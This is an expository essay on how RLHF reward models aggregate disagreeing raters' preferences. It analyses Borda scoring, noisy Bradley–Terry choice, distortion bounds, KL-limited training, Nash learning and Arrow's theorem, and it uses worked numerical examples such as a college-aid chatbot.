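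In their simulations, the error of a Bradley–Terry fit stopped shrinking as the data grew, while the error of the new method kept falling. They also used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later to estimate the average weights that people put on money and delay. With 5,000 choices, the direction of the new method's estimated weights was off by about 4 degrees, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for the Bradley–Terry fit. The improvement is real, but ignoring disagreement did little harm in this dataset.

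The method relies on all raters having the same threshold. A hasty rater has a low threshold and would look like someone with strong preferences. The weights make this worse because they rise steeply for fast answers. With b = 0.5, a choice made in 0.06 units of time counts about 20 times as much as one made in 0.25, so a few careless clicks could distort the average. Reading time is also a problem, because people can compare two sums of money in a moment but take minutes to compare two long chatbot responses, and they spend most of that time reading. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for reading time and unequal thresholds but did not test the method on language-model data. Standard preference datasets don't yet include response times, although recording them would cost almost nothing.

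## What the Borda score measures when raters disagree

If raters never make mistakes, each rater i always picks the response with the higher utility u_i(x), and raters disagree only because they want different things. A reward model fitted to their choices still ranks responses by Borda score, but the averaging has no errors to remove, so the score needs another interpretation.

### An average of percentiles

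Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters make no errors, a response's Borda score is its average percentile across raters. A response's percentile for one rater is the share of the comparison set that the rater likes less, plus half the share that the rater likes equally, counting the response itself as equally liked. With three responses and no ties, a rater's favourite has a percentile of 5/6, the second 1/2 and the last 1/6.

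The proof takes one step. Rater i's percentile for x is the chance that i prefers x to a random draw y from the comparison set, with ties counting one half. We can write it as F_i(u_i(x)), where F_i is the cumulative distribution of rater i's utilities over the set. The Borda score averages over both opponents and raters, and the order of averaging makes no difference:

Borda(x) = average over y of P(x over y) = average over i of F_i(u_i(x)).

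In the five-rater example, A is at 5/6 for three raters and at 1/6 for the other two, which averages to 0.57. The same calculation gives 0.63 for B and 0.30 for C. (The win rates of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 given earlier leave out each response's tie with itself.)

Average utility is the average over i of u_i(x), so it differs from the Borda score only in the function F_i. This function keeps the order of a rater's preferences but discards their strength. Every rater's percentiles average one half, so each rater contributes the same total across the responses. Two raters who rank the responses alike contribute identical numbers, even if one badly needs the right answer and the other hardly cares.

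Suppose a rater's utilities over a large set of responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Raising a response's utility from 0 to 1 moves it from the 50th percentile to the 84th, but raising it from 2 to 3 moves it up only about two percentile points, because few responses lie in between. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that Borda scoring tends to underweight very good and very bad outcomes.

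### The college-aid case

One example is a company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and would rather read something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly but seriously harms those who can't afford college without aid.

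Suppose the utilities are as follows.

| | Share of users | Grant information shown | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income users | 80% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Low-income users | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Borda score | | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Showing the information has the higher average utility but loses the vote 20 to 80. With only two options, the one a rater chooses is at the 75th percentile and the other is at the 25th, so a preference worth 0.1 counts as much as one worth 1. Random error in the choices can reverse this result, because it flips weak preferences more often than strong ones. If raters had reported their true utilities, an ordinary least-squares fit would have recovered the averages and ranked the options correctly.

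The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. There are four higher-income users for each low-income user, so showing the information is better on average whenever a low-income user gains more than four times what a higher-income user loses. That seems very likely, since the gain may be a place at college and the loss is having to read an irrelevant paragraph.

### When every majority is right

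Most users preferred the worse option in this case, but Borda scoring can go wrong even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with an example of three responses.

| Share of raters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Borda score | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

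A beats B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 90 to 10. Each majority prefers the option with the higher average utility, but Borda ranks B first because of its wide margin over C. The raters who prefer B to C gain only 1 unit each from getting B instead of C, while the smaller group who prefer A to B gain 7 units each from getting A instead of B.

The rankings are almost the same as those of the original five raters. If those five had the utilities in the first two rows, A would be far better than B on average. But the three raters who put A first could equally value A, B and C at 3, 2.9 and 0, while the other two value them at 0, 3 and 2.9. B would then average 2.94 and A only 1.8. Both sets of utilities are consistent with the five raters' rankings, so a defender of Borda has to argue that utilities like the second set are more typical.

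### Rank as evidence of utility

The classical argument for this treats a rater's ranking as evidence of utilities we can't observe. In 1795, Pierre-Simon Laplace judged voting rules by their expected total utility, but hardly anyone took up the idea until the late 1960s. Suppose a rater's utilities for three responses are independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The draws cut the interval into four pieces, which by symmetry have the same expected length. So the expected utility is 3/4 for the rater's first choice, 1/2 for the second and 1/4 for the third.

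When a rater ranks m responses, one that earns k Borda points has an expected utility of (k + 1)/(m + 1). Each extra point adds the same amount of expected utility, so the response with the most points also has the highest expected average utility. For the five raters, the estimates are 0.55 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.35 for C. This is a better argument for equal steps between ranks than Borda's own, which was only that we have no grounds for treating them as unequal.

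Weber (1978), in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, measured how well voting rules do under this assumption. A rule's effectiveness is 0% if its winners have, on average, no more total utility than a randomly chosen candidate, and 100% if they have as much as the best candidate. The figures below are for very large electorates and come from endolith's online transcription, *Some quotes from Weber (1978) "Comparison of Public Choice Systems"*.

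| Candidates | Name one candidate | Vote for or against k candidates (best k) | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 87.5% | 86.6% |
| 5 | 64.6% | 87.0% | 91.3% |
| 10 | 49.8% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Borda's effectiveness is √(m/(m + 1)), which approaches 100% as the number of candidates m grows. The percentile identity explains why. If a rater's utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a response with a utility of 0.7 is at about the 70th percentile, so percentile and utility are nearly equal. With only two candidates, every reasonable rule is a majority vote, which loses about 18% of the possible gain because votes don't show how much people care.

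With three candidates, Borda comes second to a rule that lets each voter vote either for one candidate or against one, because those votes carry some information about strength of preference that rankings omit. A voter who votes optimally under that rule supports their favourite when they rate the middle candidate closer to their last choice, and opposes their last choice when they rate the middle candidate closer to their favourite.

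### Other distributions of utility

The equal steps between ranks depend on the uniform distribution of utilities. In *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011) derive a rule for any distribution that maximizes expected average utility among rules that use only rankings, assuming that all the utilities are independent draws from that distribution. For each rater, the rule scores a response by the expected utility of the rank that rater gives it. This result holds for any number of raters and responses. Craig Boutilier and colleagues took the same approach in 2012 and studied how such rules perform both on average and in the worst case.

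The distribution of utility among responses determines which places in the ranking matter most. If most responses are good, the top few will be close together in utility, so the best scoring rule has its largest steps between the bottom places. If most are poor, the largest steps are between the top places. If responses tend to be either very good or very bad, as when an answer is either right or wrong, the largest steps are in the middle.

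If a rater's utilities for five responses are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the expected utilities from first place to fifth are 1.16, 0.50, 0, −0.50 and −1.16. The steps at the two ends are about a third larger than those in the middle, but Borda counts every step as one point, so it can favor the response with lower expected utility. Suppose half the raters rank X first and the other half rank it fourth, while 55% rank Y second and 45% rank it third. Y gets more Borda points per rater, 2.55 to X's 2.50, but X has the higher expected utility, 0.33 to Y's 0.27.

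But such mistakes do little harm. With five responses, normally distributed utilities and many raters, Borda achieves 99.8% of the best scoring rule's gain over a random pick. With an exponential distribution, where most responses are mediocre and a few are excellent, it still achieves 96%, even though the best rule would then make the score gap between first and second place four times the gap between fourth and fifth. If the other premises hold, a developer need not worry much about the exact shape of the distribution.

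An expected value could still be a poor guide to what a particular group of raters wants. In *Statistical utilitarianism*, Pivato (2013) argues that this problem nearly disappears in large populations. Each rater's real utility differs from the estimate, but these differences cancel out if they are independent across raters and average zero for every response. Pivato proves a general result of this kind for noisy information about utilities, then applies the approach to scoring rules such as Borda. In one example, a population of 600,000 guarantees a 99% chance that the chosen option's average utility falls short of the best by no more than about 1% of the full utility range. The guarantee is conservative, and smaller groups would often do well, but InstructGPT had only about 40 contractors.

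Having many raters doesn't favour Borda in particular. Pivato (2014) shows that, under some assumptions about how utilities are distributed, any rule that elects the Condorcet winner also selects the option with the highest total utility in a large population. This holds, for example, when the differences in utility between any two responses are spread symmetrically around their average, as they are with the normal distributions in the previous section.

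### Similar responses and unequal stakes

For Borda to follow average utility, each rater's utilities should be spread roughly evenly over the comparison set, and the gap between worst and best should be about the same for every rater. Real response sets often violate the first condition. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's responses to one prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, with many versions differing only in wording, order or length. A rater who likes one version will usually like the others nearly as much. Pivato calls it "highly unrealistic" to assume that one person's utilities for different options are independent.

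The example of the five raters shows what can go wrong. Suppose C is a copy of B with a typing error, so everyone slightly prefers B to C, and A is a quite different answer. There are then effectively only two independent utilities, one for A and one shared by B and C. If each is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the higher of a rater's two utilities has an expected value of 2/3 and the lower has 1/3.

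| | Estimate if all three are independent | Estimate if C is a near-copy of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The rankings are the same in both columns, but A is the better guess in the second. B won under Borda because all five raters preferred it to C, but in the second column that preference is very slight because B and C are near-copies. An estimate that accounted for their similarity would give much less weight to a small difference in rank between them. A standard reward model doesn't do this, because it is fitted only to the fact that raters chose B over C.

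Simulated elections give some reason to think that ordinary correlation between options does less harm. Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, placed voters and candidates in a space of political positions, so that each voter gave similar utilities to candidates who stood close together. Borda did well at electing both Condorcet winners and candidates with high average utility, and it did much better than counting first choices. But seven of nine responses from one model could easily be near-duplicates, which seldom happens with candidates in an election. I would therefore trust the statistical defence for varied responses but not for paraphrases.

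The college-aid case doesn't meet the other condition, because the two groups have very different amounts at stake. If we estimated utilities from rank alone, each user's preferred option would get 2/3 and the other 1/3, for averages of 0.40 with the grant information and 0.60 without it. The true averages are 0.52 and 0.40. The estimates are too low for both groups when the information is shown and too high for both when it isn't, so adding more users of the same kind would not make the errors cancel. Rank is good evidence of utility only if people who favour one response don't care systematically more than people who favour another.

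### Should strength of preference count?

Some people would reply that raters ought to have equal weight however strongly they feel. Average utility can give a few people enormous influence. If 1% of users would gain 100 units each from a chatbot that praises their cause, and everyone else would lose 1 unit, the praise raises average utility. Borda scoring would give that 1% of users only 1% of the weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

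Pivato also gives several practical reasons to distrust reported strength of preference: we have no agreed way to compare one person's utility with another's, people often misjudge what will make them happy, and they may exaggerate to get their way. Suppose the company in the college-aid case asks for ratings between 0 and 1 and averages them. Showing the information wins if everyone rates honestly, but loses if just over a sixth of the higher-income users report 0 and 1 instead of 0.4 and 0.5.

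One remedy is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, which is called relative utilitarianism. With two options, this is the same as a majority vote, so rescaling and Borda scoring both imply that the chatbot shouldn't show the grant information. With three or more, the methods can differ. In the earlier example where every majority was right, rescaling gives A an average of 0.60, B 0.43 and C 0.30, which is the same order as average utility. So giving raters equal weight doesn't require Borda scoring, which also ignores how much each rater prefers one option to another. But rescaling requires ratings instead of comparisons, and raters can still exaggerate by pushing their middle options towards 0 or 1.

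Equal weight in the count also doesn't mean equal concern for people's welfare. In the college-aid case, the worst-off users get 0.4 if the chatbot shows the information and 0 if it doesn't, so someone who cares most about the worst-off should also want to show it. Apesteguia and colleagues derive an approximately best scoring rule for that aim. For three responses and uniform utilities, it gives 1 point for first place, 0.75 for second and 0 for last, which penalises responses that some raters rank last. But with two options, this rule is also a majority vote, so the low-income students are still outvoted.

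Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as rewarding breadth of acceptance over depth of support. Critics object that this favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Borda's preference for compromise also depends only on how raters rank responses, not on how much they value each one. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, and an egalitarian would choose the first. But if these are the only two options, Borda scores them the same, because half the raters prefer each.

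The case for equal weight is strongest when people have similar amounts at stake and no one can check their claims about how strongly they feel, as with taste in jokes. It is much weaker when developers have good evidence, beyond what people report about their feelings, that one group needs something far more. With financial aid, for example, developers know that a grant matters more to a student who can't otherwise pay.

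In this example they could also avoid the choice. The conflict arises because the reward model isn't given a user's income. If the chatbot asked whether a student needed financial help and showed the grant information only to those who did, both groups would get what they prefer, and average utility would rise to 0.60.

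## How much average utility Borda can lose under noisy choice

In the college-aid case, users voted 80 to 20 against a chatbot that shows information about the Pell Grant, although showing it had the higher average utility. That count assumed that users never make mistakes. Suppose instead that they choose by the Bradley–Terry formula. The higher-income users (80%) lose 0.1 units of utility if they see the information and the low-income users (20%) gain 1, so the win rate for showing it is

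0.8 × σ(−0.1β) + 0.2 × σ(β).

| β | Higher-income users choose it | Low-income users choose it | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 73.1% | 52.6% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 88.1% | 53.6% |
| 5 | 37.8% | 99.3% | 50.1% |
| 10 | 26.9% | 100.0% | 41.5% |
| No noise | 0% | 100% | 20.0% |

In this case, Borda scoring picks the better option whenever raters are noisy enough (β below about 5.04), but not when they are very accurate.

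### How noise carries intensity

With β = 1, higher-income users care so little about the choice that they pick the option they like less 47.5% of the time, and their votes nearly cancel out. Each low-income user moves the win rate about nine times as far from 50% as a higher-income user does, close to the ten-to-one ratio of their stakes. With less noise, at β = 10, the ratio is only about two to one. Without noise, both kinds of user always vote for what they prefer, so their votes count the same.

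The slope of the logistic curve at zero is β/4, so if β is small, the win rate of x over y is roughly

1/2 + (β/4) × (average utility of x − average utility of y).

The difference in average utility here is 0.12, so with β = 1 the approximation gives 53.0%, while the exact figure is 52.6%. In this range, ranking responses by Borda score is nearly the same as ranking them by average utility.

But noisier choices need more data. With β = 0.1, it would take about 75,000 comparisons to have a 95% chance that the majority favours showing the information, compared with about 510 with β = 2.

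For the argument to work, people must also make more mistakes when they care less about the choice. In Condorcet's model, every choice has the same chance of being wrong. If that chance were 30% for all users, showing the information would get 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 38% of the choices, and would still lose. Developers therefore can't get the benefit by flipping some labels at random after collecting them. It is plausible that people make fewer mistakes when they care more, but the Bradley–Terry model also assumes an exact curve relating the error rate to the difference in utility.

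### Distortion with and without noise

In 2006, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion, a measure of how badly a rule can do. It is based on the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the rule delivers. In the college-aid case without noise, this ratio is 0.52/0.40, or 1.3. Distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible populations of raters, so a rule with a distortion of 3 always delivers at least a third of the best average.

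In the results below, every utility is between 0 and 1, which gives β a definite meaning. A rater with β = 4.6 who compares a response worth 1 with a response worth 0 picks the wrong one 1% of the time, and a rater with β = 2.2 does so 10% of the time.

Without noise, Borda's distortion is unbounded. In an example with four responses, A to D, a third of the raters value A at 1, a third value C at 1 and a third value D at 1. Every rater values B at 0.001 and the remaining two responses at 0, and ranks those two by coin toss. B is everyone's second choice, so it gets 2 Borda points from each rater, while the other three responses average 1.33. Borda therefore picks B, although A, C and D each have 333 times its average utility. If raters valued B at only a millionth, they would still rank it second, and the ratio would be 333,333.

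If the same raters instead choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 5, the two thirds who have no interest in A can barely tell it from B, and they pick B over A only 50.1% of the time. B's average win rate drops to 34%, while A, C and D get 55% each. For B to win, these indifferent raters would have to pick it over A about three quarters of the time, which requires B to be worth about 1.1/β. Even then, A's average utility would be only about 0.3β times B's. To win under noisy choice, a response has to be worth something to many raters, and the minimum it must be worth is proportional to 1/β.

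### The bounds

Gölz and colleagues proved that some loss is unavoidable. If each rater makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

K = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when the number of responses is large. K is close to β/2 unless β is small. The proof uses the populations described earlier, in which every pair splits 50–50 although one response is much better on average. With β = 5, the example with averages of 0.2 and 0.08 has a ratio of 2.5, almost the full K of 2.53. If raters make several comparisons each, the same limit applies to any rule that rarely picks a response that loses to all the others. Maximal lotteries, which choose among responses at random with carefully set probabilities, achieve exactly K.

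Borda does worse. Gölz and colleagues showed that its distortion is above K for every β, at least approximately β when β is large, and never more than K². Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lowered the upper bound for large β to 2K. This equals β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), or about 2.2 at β = 1 and 5.1 at β = 5. They proved the same bound for the Copeland rule. Neither K² nor 2K depends on the number of responses.

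The June 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues still gives the older bound, which grows with β². The older bound is tighter when β is below about 3.8, because K is then less than 2 and K² is less than 2K. The last column of this table uses whichever bound is smaller.

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Best guarantee for any rule (K) | Borda's distortion is at least | Borda's distortion is at most |
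|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 3.48 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 10.00 |

With very noisy raters, Borda achieves at least 85% of the best possible average utility, and no rule could guarantee much more. With accurate raters, Borda can lose most of that utility.

The proof by Gölz and colleagues uses a population with the kind of structure that makes Borda lose the most average utility. Here is a version with concrete numbers and β = 5.

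| Share of raters | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| 16% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 64% | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Average utility | 0.276 | 0.200 | 0.086 |

Raters prefer a to b 50.1% of the time, c to b 50.7% of the time, and a to c 58.2% of the time. If b makes up 94% of the responses that developers draw for comparison, and a and c make up 3% each, the Borda scores of a and c depend almost entirely on how often raters prefer each one to b. Borda picks c because its score is 0.5039 and a's is 0.5032, even though raters prefer a to both b and c more often than not, and a has 3.2 times c's average utility.

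### Why the loss has a limit

A straight line in place of the logistic curve would make win rates depend only on average utilities, so the proofs enclose the curve between two lines. For a difference in utility d between 0 and 1,

1/2 + c × d ≤ σ(βd) ≤ 1/2 + s × d, with s = β/4 and c = σ(β) − 1/2.

The steep line, with slope s, is the tangent to the curve at d = 0. The shallow line, with slope c, joins the curve's points at d = 0 and d = 1. When β = 5, s is 1.25 and c is 0.49. K is the ratio s/c.

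Write U(x) for the average utility of x. Let W be the Borda winner and B the response with the highest average utility, and imagine a worthless response with utility 0 for everyone. Against any other response y:

- W's win rate exceeds the worthless response's by at most s × U(W), because the curve is never steeper than s.
- B's win rate exceeds the worthless response's by at least c × (U(B) − U(y)). Raters who like B at least as much as y pick B at least c × d more than half the time, and they pick the worthless response at most half the time. For the other raters, B does no worse than the worthless response, and the difference d is negative.
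- The worthless response wins at most 1/2 − c × U(y) of the time.

Now average over the opponents y, and let M be their average utility. W has at least as high an average win rate as B, so by the first two points

s × U(W) ≥ c × (U(B) − M).

The average of all Borda scores is 1/2, so W's score is at least 1/2. By the first and third points,

s × U(W) ≥ c × M.

Adding the two inequalities removes M and leaves 2s × U(W) ≥ c × U(B). Thus U(B) is at most 2K times U(W). (This leaves out the direct contest between W and B. If W wins that contest, the straight lines give the better bound K at once. If W loses it, both inequalities hold without it.)

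Gölz and colleagues applied the same two lines to each win rate separately, which introduces a factor of K each time and gives K² overall. Alipour and Goyal improved on this for large β by comparing W and B against the same opponent, so that most of the opponent's effect cancels. For the Copeland rule, they used the fact that its winner either beats B or beats some response that beats B.

The proof relies only on the Borda winner W having an average win rate of at least B's and at least one half, and on the curve having a limited slope at zero. The slope is limited because choices are noisy. As β grows, the curve approaches a vertical step, s grows without limit, and the guarantee disappears.

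### Plurality and Copeland

Noise reverses the usual ranking of voting rules by distortion. The classical results assume that voters rank options accurately and that each voter's utilities add up to 1. Under these assumptions, plurality voting, which counts only first choices, has a distortion of at most m² with m options. Its winner is the first choice of at least 1/m of the voters, and each of those voters gets at least 1/m of their total utility from it. No deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion lower than a constant multiple of m², and the distortion of Borda and Copeland has no limit. Alipour and Goyal remark that this counterintuitive result has limited the influence of distortion on the practical design of voting systems.

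With noisy rankings from the Plackett–Luce model, plurality's distortion grows with the number of options or exponentially with β, whichever is less. Suppose there are 100 responses and β = 5. 2% of raters value response W at 1 and the rest at 0, while the other 98% value W at 0 and the rest at 1. W gets about 1.2% of first places, and each other response gets just under 1.0% because the 98% split their first places among 99 equally good responses. Plurality therefore picks W, which gives an average utility of 0.02 instead of 0.98. Borda avoids this mistake because each of the other responses beats W in about 97% of rankings.

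Using voters' least-liked options as well as their favourites only partly helps plurality. Under plurality veto, voters first give a token to their favourite option, then take turns removing tokens from the options they like least. Alipour and Goyal show that, over a wide range of β, the rule's distortion is at least β × log(m)/6, so it still grows slowly with the number of options, m. A rule that adopts the first choice of a random voter can lose a factor of nearly m.

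These results support using all the pairs in a ranking, as InstructGPT's researchers did, instead of only the first choices. They don't favor Borda over Copeland, which has the same upper bound on distortion and also has a distortion of at least about β for large β. In the worst case, both rules lose about twice as much as maximal lotteries, and part of that gap comes from always choosing a single winner. Alipour and Goyal prove that any deterministic rule that uses win rates rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about 0.625β for large β, against 0.5β for maximal lotteries.

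### What changes under a KL limit

These results assume that training can make the language model always give the winning response. In practice, developers use a KL penalty or limit to keep the trained model close to the reference model, so the fair comparison is with the best model that the limit allows. Under that comparison, the guarantee does not hold for RLHF.

Borda's bound applies only to the response with the top score. If the KL limit prevents the trained model from choosing that response, the model has to choose among the others, and their order may be badly wrong. Gölz and colleagues construct the following example with β = 5.

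| Share of raters | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |

Almost everyone prefers c, and without a KL limit RLHF would rightly pick it. Suppose that 99% of the responses drawn for comparison are c, while the reference model never writes c and writes a and b half the time each. A KL limit of log 2 then allows the trained model to always write a or always write b, but it can't write c at all.

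The reward model ranks a and b almost entirely by how often they beat c, which b does 3.6% of the time and a only 3.2%. The small group that loves b always picks it, while the large group likes c so much more than a that its mild liking for a barely raises a's win rate. So b gets the higher reward, and RLHF moves the model to b, giving an average utility of 0.03 instead of 0.194. The ratio of 6.5 already exceeds Borda's limit of 5.07 without a KL constraint. Raters comparing a and b directly prefer a 71% of the time, but the data contain almost no such comparisons.

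The loss in this construction grows exponentially with β. With β = 10, the large group can value a at 0.1 and the small group can be as small as 0.045% of raters, which makes the ratio about 220. More than 99.9% of the responses drawn must then be c. DPO has the same problem because it is equivalent to RLHF in this setting.

RLHF can do even worse if developers don't draw the two responses in a pair independently. Gölz and colleagues state that, for any β, some ways of choosing pairs then leave its distortion unbounded. Some responses can be compared mostly with strong responses and others mostly with weak ones, which the sampling condition in the Borda theorem rules out. Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous AI models. It ranks the models with a Bradley–Terry fit and deliberately shows new and highly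 ranked models more often.

A later analysis makes these results much less alarming for ordinary RLHF. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study RLHF with rewards clipped to a fixed range. They trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the distribution of responses that raters compare and the distribution that the reference model produces. Let B be a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequencies in the two distributions. In what they call a representative regime, distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B. If the two distributions are the same, it grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible rate.

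In the example above, c makes up 99% of the draws but the reference model never writes it, so no finite B exists. If no response were more than 100 times as common in one distribution as in the other, B would be 4.6. Developers can keep the mismatch small by drawing the responses for comparison from the model they are about to train. Reusing comparisons from an older model or mixing in responses from other companies' models increases the mismatch.

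Nash learning from human feedback, which applies maximal lotteries directly to language models, avoids the problem. It searches for a model that no other permitted model beats on average, so it never relies on scores from comparisons with responses that are out of reach. Gölz and colleagues prove that it keeps the guarantee K for any reference model, any KL limit and any way of choosing pairs. According to Halpern and colleagues, the guarantee also holds with a KL penalty instead of a limit, if the trained model is compared only with models no further from the reference model than it is.

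### Utilities as distances

In another branch of this research, voters and options are points in a space, and the distance between a voter and an option measures how bad that option is for the voter. A rule's distortion is then the worst-case ratio between the average distance from voters to its winner and the smallest average distance from voters to any option.

Borda does badly here when raters are accurate. In one example, 89% of raters are at position 0 on a line and 11% are at position 1. Response B is at 0, response W is at 1, and eight more responses are just beyond 1. The large group ranks B first and W second, while the small group ranks W first and B last. With up to 9 points per rater, W averages 8.11 and B averages 8.01, so Borda picks W. But raters' average distance is 0.89 from W and only 0.11 from B, a ratio of about 8, which can be larger with more responses beyond 1. Copeland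 picks B, which 89% of raters prefer to every other response.

Alipour and Goyal report that Copeland also has the better distance-based guarantee when voters are noisy. In those results, a voter's choice probabilities depend on the ratio of their distances to the two options instead of the difference. A voter 1 and 2 units away from the options chooses with the same probabilities as one who is 10 and 20 units away.

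Distances may not suit AI responses. Gölz and colleagues point out that they impose a strong condition: if one person likes both x and y, then anyone else who likes x must also like y. But two people can enjoy the same joke and disagree about a political answer. Still, this branch of the research shows that whether Borda and Copeland tie depends on how one models utility. If nearby responses do appeal to the same people, the evidence favours Copeland.

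### What a worst-case bound justifies

If its assumptions hold, a distortion bound guarantees that a rule won't fall short of the best average utility by more than a known factor, whatever the raters prefer and however many responses there are. Plurality's guarantee is much weaker, because with many responses its distortion grows exponentially with β. The bound doesn't measure how well Borda usually does, and it can be a poor way to choose between rules. Picking one of four responses at random guarantees at least a quarter of the best average utility in expectation, because it picks the best response a quarter of the time. With β = 5, Borda's general bound guarantees only about a fifth, but this doesn't mean that developers would do better to ignore the raters.

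Losses near the bound require a small group with a very strong preference and a large group with a very weak one, and sometimes also a lopsided choice of pairs. With independent, normally distributed utilities, Borda lost almost nothing even without noise. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) provides some evidence from real preferences. It used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one noisy comparison per person, then measured the loss with ratings that had been held back. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for whichever group it served worst.

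Their own method, which can serve different responses to different groups, reduced this to 1.08. In theory it matches the guarantee K for every group at once, even if the groups overlap, and its loss nearly vanishes for groups whose members share a favourite response. The college-aid case fits that description if the chatbot knows which users have low incomes. A bound on the population's average can't protect low-income users this way, because a rule can have a good average while leaving a small group with almost no utility.

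The use of a ratio is also questionable. Alipour and Goyal note that raters in the model respond to differences in utility, while distortion is a ratio of utilities. In the example where Borda picked c over a, their average utilities were 0.086 and 0.276, for a ratio of 3.2. Adding 0.5 to everyone's utility from every response would leave all the choices the same but lower the ratio to 1.3. Because choices can't show where zero is, a developer who quotes a distortion bound needs some other reason to think that a utility of 0 means a worthless response.

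Gölz and colleagues suggest β = 4.6 as an example, which assumes that people pick the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time. Nash learning then has a distortion of 2.34, which they call "quite reasonable", while Borda's is between 3.1 and 4.7. If people make this mistake 10% of the time, Borda's distortion is at most 1.9. Whether the guarantee is reassuring therefore depends heavily on how often people make this mistake, which nobody can determine from ordinary preference data.

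### Raters with different amounts of noise

These proofs all assume that every rater has the same β. Real raters differ in how much they know about a topic, how carefully they read and how much time they have. Since we can't distinguish β from the strength of a preference by looking at choices, Borda scoring gives more influence to careful raters, whether or not they have more at stake.

In the college-aid case, this can decide the outcome.

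| β of higher-income users | β of low-income users | Win rate for showing the information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 52.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 50.1% |
| 1 | 5 | 57.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 44.8% |

The better option wins in the first three rows and loses in the last, where the users who need the information also make noisier choices. This could easily happen, because a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant may not realise that the paragraph about it matters. Noise is supposed to help reveal strong preferences, but in this case it hides one.

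The straight-line proof still holds if β varies, but the steep line must use the largest β among the raters and the shallow line the smallest. If β ranges from 1 to 5, Borda's ceiling rises from 5.1 to 10.8. If some group chooses completely at random, its β is 0 and the shallow line is flat. There is then no ceiling, because that group's choices don't depend on what it wants.

Differences in β do much less harm if they are unrelated to what people want, because the proof can then use averages over the raters instead of the extremes. If half the raters have β = 1 and half have β = 5, with the same mix of preferences in each half, the ceiling is about 4.1, which is lower than if everyone had β = 5. Careless raters in general are therefore less of a concern for a developer than carelessness concentrated in a group with unusual needs. Asking the same raters some questions twice and comparing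 how often each group changes its answers would give a first indication of whether carelessness is concentrated this way, although people also change their answers more often when they care less about the choice.

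## How the winner depends on which responses are compared

Three of the five raters in the running example prefer A to B, but a reward model fitted to all their comparisons ranks B first, because every rater also prefers B to C. If the developers leave C out, A wins, even though no rater has changed their mind about A or B. Including C changes which response the chatbot learns to write, although C itself cannot win. Unlike election candidates, who choose to run, C is included because a language model happened to produce it.

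### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow made a condition against this kind of dependence the centre of a famous theorem in 1950. In Arrow's framework the set of options is fixed, and an option that "does not run" is one that every voter ranks last. A rule takes the voters' rankings and returns one collective ranking, possibly with ties. Arrow asked for four things:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a ranking for every possible combination of voters' rankings.
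- Pareto principle: if every voter prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- Nondictatorship: no single voter's preferences always decide the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every voter orders x and y the same way in two sets of ballots, the rule must order x and y the same way in both.

The theorem is that no rule meets all four conditions when there are three or more options. Borda meets the first three but not the last. Suppose the two raters who rank B, C, A move C to the bottom, giving B, A, C. Every rater still orders A and B as before, but A's total rises from 6 points to 8 while B's stays at 7.

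Borda isn't unusual in failing Arrow's independence condition, since any rule that meets the other three conditions must fail it in some cases. Majority comparison of each pair satisfies it, but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. But some rules are more stable than others. The Copeland rule picks A here with or without C, and in general it still picks a Condorcet winner when losing options are removed.

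### Maskin's defence of Borda

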